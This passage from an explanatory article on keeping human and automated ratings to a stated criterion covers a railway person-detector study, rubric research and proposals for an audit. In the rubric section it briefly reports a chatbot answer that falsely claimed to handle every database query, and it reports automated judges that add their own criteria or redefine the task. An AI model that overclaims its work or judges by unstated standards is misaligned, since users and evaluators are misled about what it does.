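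A consideration that fails one of these conditions may still deserve attention. Some of Müller's raters wanted the AI to highlight an empty pram on the tracks, although its task was to detect people. Marking the detector down for missing the pram would be unfair to its developers and would not make the train safer. The railway could instead add obstacles such as prams to the detector's task, or make sure another part of the train detects them.

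## What brings ratings back to the stated criterion?

Whether a remedy works should depend on why raters went beyond the criterion. The table lists seven remedies, how far researchers have tested each, and when each should help.

| Remedy | Status | Should help if |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer instructions | Used in the train study, but without a comparison group | Raters misread the question |
| Small checks instead of one judgment | Tested on news summaries | Raters answer an easier question |
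| A separate scale for danger or style | Some evidence from surveys, only an idea for rating AI | Raters want to report something nobody asked about |
| Hiding the model's name | In use on Arena | Reputation affects the score |
| Rating parts, or allowing extra credit | Parts compared with wholes in the train study, extra credit only proposed | One bad moment outweighs the rest, or the scale has no room for praise |
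| Training raters or using experts | Only proposed for person detectors | Practice can separate danger from detection |
| Written rubrics | Tested on chatbot answers | Raters fill in a vague criterion in their own ways |

### Clearer instructions

Müller warned all her raters that the AI could not judge danger, so we don't know how much the danger would have affected their scores without the warning. The warning may have halved the effect or done nothing.

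The instructions also allowed a broader interpretation. According to *How Humans Evaluate AI Systems for Person Detection in Automatic Train Operation*, the video explained that the AI might not have attended to all relevant areas, and a label on each highlighted picture described the highlights as what the AI had attended to. A viewer could easily consider the tracks the most relevant area. A stricter version would drop the word "job", ask what share of the people the AI had found, and repeat beside the slider that everyone counts equally.

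In their position paper on evaluating language models, *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) recommend looking for unclear cases before the real rating begins. They describe a procedure in which workers collect ambiguous examples, someone labels a few of them, and the labelled examples go into the instructions. For example, the question "Is there a dog in this image?" leaves it unclear whether to count a wolf or a dog that is only partly visible. For a person detector, the unclear cases might include a poster with people on it or a car whose driver is out of sight.

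When instructions are too long to remember, raters work more slowly and agree less. Agreement doesn't fully show whether new instructions worked, since raters can misread them in the same way.

### Small checks instead of one judgment

The best-tested remedy is to have raters check for single facts, as Liu and colleagues' workers did with news summaries. A summary that contains four of the ten facts in the reference scores 0.4. The workers' agreement on these checks was 0.76, compared with 0.22 for a general rating of coverage.

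Most of the improvement in agreement seems to come from splitting up the judgment, though having a reference summary to compare with could also have made checking facts easier. When Liu and colleagues asked workers for a general rating of how well each summary matched the reference, agreement was only 0.27. The fact checks also covered more articles, which may explain some of the difference.

The reference changed what raters rewarded. Across the 12 AI systems, general ratings against the reference correlated at 0.76 with the fact scores after the penalty for long summaries, while ratings of coverage without the reference had almost no correlation with them. Raters with a reference also gave longer summaries lower scores (a correlation of −0.55), whereas the others had given them higher scores. So giving people something concrete to compare with can bring their average closer to the criterion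 even while they still disagree about individual summaries.

Fact lists give the main event no more weight than a minor detail, and an invented claim doesn't lower the score unless someone checks for it separately. If the reference summary is poor, the score is unreliable. The method also takes a lot of work. The researchers spent more than 150 hours on in-house annotation for 2,500 articles, or at least three and a half minutes per article, though they can reuse the same facts to evaluate any later system.

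One way to bring ratings of a person detector back to the stated criterion is to ask raters only whether the AI highlighted a particular person. This should work whatever their reason for considering danger, but it stops them from saying how bad a miss was, which is sometimes more useful to know.

### A separate scale for danger

Raters may lower a score because the form gives them no other place to complain. The marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker call this response substitution. In their example, described in Kellogg Insight's *Answering Unasked Questions*, a restaurant customer who is annoyed about the service is asked about the food, and uses her answer to express her opinion of the restaurant. Gal and Rucker warned that consumers do this when a survey doesn't give them enough opportunity to express themselves, according to Research Live (2010).

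Graham and Coppock (2021) found something similar in political surveys. After allegations against the American politician Roy Moore, a poll asked people whether the news made them support him more or less. More evangelical Christians answered "more" than "less". They argue that such questions exaggerate the effect of news, partly because people use them to say what they think of the candidate.

A second slider for danger would let people rating a detector record separately that a miss could have killed someone. It would be easy to add, and it would suit the participants who told Müller they had deducted points because the AI ignored a dangerous object, since they already knew what they wanted to report.

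Giving raters a separate scale for other qualities would help less with influences they don't notice. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment could rate how much they liked the teacher on its own scale, but their liking still affected their ratings of his appearance and accent. Hosking and colleagues' workers could mark an answer as irrelevant, but they also marked irrelevant answers as factually wrong more often. Neither experiment included a version without the separate scale, where the spillover might have been worse.

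The order of the questions is also a problem. Asking about danger first lets raters express their complaint, but it also reminds them of danger just before they judge detection. An experiment could compare both orders with asking only the detection question.

### Hiding the name, or the tracks

Arena hides models' names until people have voted, although some voters recognise a model by its style. Elangovan and colleagues advise shuffling which model appears as A and which as B, so raters can't learn to recognise a model by its position.

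Hiding clues about authorship beyond the name can damage the material being judged. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), people compared research papers written by humans and by AI. The researchers removed the figures, appendices and references to hide which were which. They acknowledge that this may have made some papers look incomplete, especially the human ones.

Cropping the railway picture around each person, which Müller did not test, could hide danger in a similar way. The rater would see whether the person is highlighted but not where the tracks are, so position could not influence the rating even if people can't help noticing danger. However, surroundings help people recognise a figure half hidden behind a bush, so raters might overlook some of the people they are supposed to check.

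### Parts, wholes and extra credit

In the train study, raters gave faulty sequences lower scores when they judged the whole sequence than when they judged each image. Scoring each image and averaging the results keeps a few bad images from dominating and shows under what conditions the detector fails, but it requires ten scores instead of one. Müller points out that auditors who collect only the single score need not worry about leniency. Her analysis doesn't show whether danger affects image scores any less than whole-sequence scores.

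She also suggests showing the images in random order. A rater who has watched someone walk behind a bush knows that the patch of blue in the next image is a person, but a detector that processes each image separately lacks that information. Random order would be fairer to such a detector and would probably raise its scores. Müller doubts that more lenient scores are desirable where safety is at stake.

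Her proposed scale with zero in the middle could even move ratings further from the stated criterion, because raters who care about danger could then also add points for finding endangered people. The scale would be more useful to researchers who want to know why danger affects ratings than to an auditor who wants a score that reflects only detection.

### Trained raters and experts

Experts may spot mistakes that lay people miss, but they also have more ideas about what a good system should do. The train drivers in Müller and Schmidt's interviews thought about people's actions and states of mind, so they might find it harder than students to ignore these and just count highlights.

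The choice of raters can change the result considerably. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research that found almost no correlation between online workers' and experts' ratings of summaries. A low correlation doesn't show which group kept to the criterion, though, so hiring experts doesn't guarantee that the ratings will follow it.

Training raters to give less similar scores for different qualities could make them less accurate. Similar scores can be a sign of the halo effect, but they can also be correct. *Nature and consequences of halo error*, a critical review of research on ratings, argues that psychologists' usual view of halo was wrong or problematic in all its main parts, because good qualities often do go together and it is hard to separate this from error.

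Training raters on sequences where the correct detection score is known would make more sense. They could score two sequences in which the AI misses the same number of equally visible people, on the tracks in one and off the tracks in the other, and get feedback if their scores differ. This would show whether practice helps, but it would take up the raters' time, which is expensive.

### Written rubrics

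A rubric is a written list of what a good answer must contain. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much a rubric's quality matters. They collected 1,147 pairs of chatbot answers for which people had already chosen the better one. In many pairs, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident.

Experts wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no checks for each request without seeing the answers. Two of them worked independently, and a senior reviewer combined their lists. Two other people judged a random sample of 100 pairs of answers. They chose the better answer 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini. Guessing would give 50%. When Gemini judged the pairs, it scored 83% with the human rubrics and 54% with the Gemini ones. The source of the rubric made a difference of about 30 points, compared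 with 7 to 9 points for whether a person or Gemini applied it.

All the human raters had a rubric, so the experiment doesn't show that rubrics improve human judgment. Automated judges were tested with and without one. GPT-5.1 chose correctly 51.5% of the time with no rubric, 54.6% with its own and 82.9% with the human one. The pairs of answers were selected to be hard, so the improvement on ordinary answers may be smaller.

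One user in the collection asked for code to convert every possible database query from one language to another. The human rubric included a check that the answer says this is unrealistic. The model's rubric instead called for particular software libraries that the user had never mentioned, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything. Another user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years, without giving an interest rate. Under the human rubric, the right response was to ask for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded a calculation based on a guessed rate.

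In both cases, the good rubric went beyond the literal request. Its writers had worked out what the user needed and written it down before anyone saw an answer, so raters judged every answer by the same wider standard. A rubric can therefore make explicit the judgment that raters would otherwise apply privately. But Zhang and colleagues warn that yes-or-no checks may miss differences of degree in creative writing.

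### Do automated judges keep to the criterion?

Replacing human raters with a language model, which can receive the full criterion with every item, may not solve the problem. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) gave several models increasingly detailed instructions about the quality they were to judge. Highly detailed instructions improved the match with human judgments only a little. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, uses no instructions but sometimes matched human judgments better, especially on the quality of the writing.

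A model's overall verdict may also be only weakly related to its own scores on the criteria. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models compare pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then choose an overall winner. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in the verdicts the five scores could not explain.

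| Judge | Unexplained variation in verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The instructions explain some of this inconsistency. They told the judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the kind of question, but the calculation used the same weights throughout, so a judge that sensibly gave safety more weight in medical questions would have looked less consistent. But the scores for most pairs of criteria also had correlations above 0.93, so the judges hardly distinguished between qualities as different as style and correctness.

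Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a more direct test. They reversed the criterion and kept the answer the same, which should have reversed every verdict. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, so poor wording may explain some of the failures.

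Newer judges do better in some ways. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges on edits that should affect the verdict and edits that shouldn't. They scored 0.945 out of 1 for staying steady when an edit was irrelevant, but only 0.319 for changing their verdict when an edit altered the quality they were judging. They often noticed when an edit broadened a claim but largely missed when one made it more definite. Hosking and colleagues' workers were similarly swayed by confident wording.

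*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives the most detailed recent comparison. Its judges included GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In all seven collections where most criteria had several levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On essays by language learners, agreement was 0.38 among the judges, 0.18 between judges and people, and 0.50 among human raters. The general pattern held when the judges scored one criterion at a time, and with more reasoning or more expensive models.

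A judge can disagree with people and still follow the criterion. The people had each collection's original instructions, while the judges worked from the researchers' version of the criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch note that unwritten habits among the raters could explain why the judges were usually stricter. If so, the judges may have followed the text more literally than the people did. On one collection of chatbot replies, the judges matched the human labels better than the raters matched one another (0.53 against 0.46).

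The evidence that judges go beyond a rubric is clearer. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which two answers about drinking water both passed every check, and the judge chose one because it fitted better with healthy habits, which the rubric didn't mention. In another, the judge noted that an answer lacked the complete piece of code the rubric required, but preferred it for its explanation. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that judges may even change the definition of the task, which is very close to task shift.

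Automated judges seem most reliable when the rubric leaves them little to decide. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that cheap and expensive models gave almost identical scores to exam answers, with the choice of judge accounting for 0.2% of the variation. It found no preference for long answers. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. Nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from including the official answer, which many evaluations don't have.

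Hiding names from judges is also worthwhile, even when the judge is an LLM, because reputations can affect ratings. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that telling an LLM that a well-known investor or entrepreneur, such as Elon Musk, backed a business model shifted its assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points.

### An audit that reports detection and danger separately

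In February 2025, safe.trAIn, a German project on driverless regional trains, said its challenges included the lack of a safety standard for AI perception on railways and unclear requirements for assessing AI. The protocol proposed below for a person detector combines several of the remedies, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. The auditors write down the detector's task and the conditions in which it must work, such as weather and type of track. A German specification for describing such conditions already exists, as Fraunhofer IKS's *safe.trAIn* explains. The auditors also settle unclear cases, for example that a driver visible inside a car counts as a person and an empty pram doesn't.
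2. They choose scenes with similar numbers of equally visible people on and off the tracks, at each of the three distances in Müller's study. The images from Tagiew and colleagues could supply some of these, and simulation the rest.
3. Two people independently mark everyone in the images before seeing what the detector found, and a third settles disagreements. A program compares these marks with the detector's highlights and counts misses and false alarms. Nobody gives detection a general score.
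4. Several train drivers rate how much danger each person is in. They know the train's speed and route but see only the original footage, so they can't tell whom the detector missed.
5. The auditors report the misses at each level of danger and the false alarms separately. If an official needs a single score, the weights must be public before testing starts.
6. Everyone can write comments about other problems, such as a pram on the tracks. These go to the engineers responsible for the whole train and don't change the detector's results.

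Suppose two detectors, C and D, process the same scenes containing 1,000 different people.

| Result | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, high danger (100 people) | 5 | 1 |
| Missed, medium danger (300 people) | 12 | 9 |
| Missed, low danger (600 people) | 30 | 50 |
| Share of all people detected | 95.3% | 94.0% |
| False alarms | 20 | 35 |

An engineer who wants to find as many people as possible would choose C. An official would look first at the people in high danger, where D did better, and might then ask whether D's extra false alarms would stop the train too often. Both can use the same audit without guessing how much the danger affected a rater's score.

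The official should still be careful with the top row, because with only 100 people in high danger, the difference between five misses and one could easily be chance. Even a detector that missed none of them could have a true miss rate of up to about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditors would need about 3,000 separate encounters with people in high danger and no misses.
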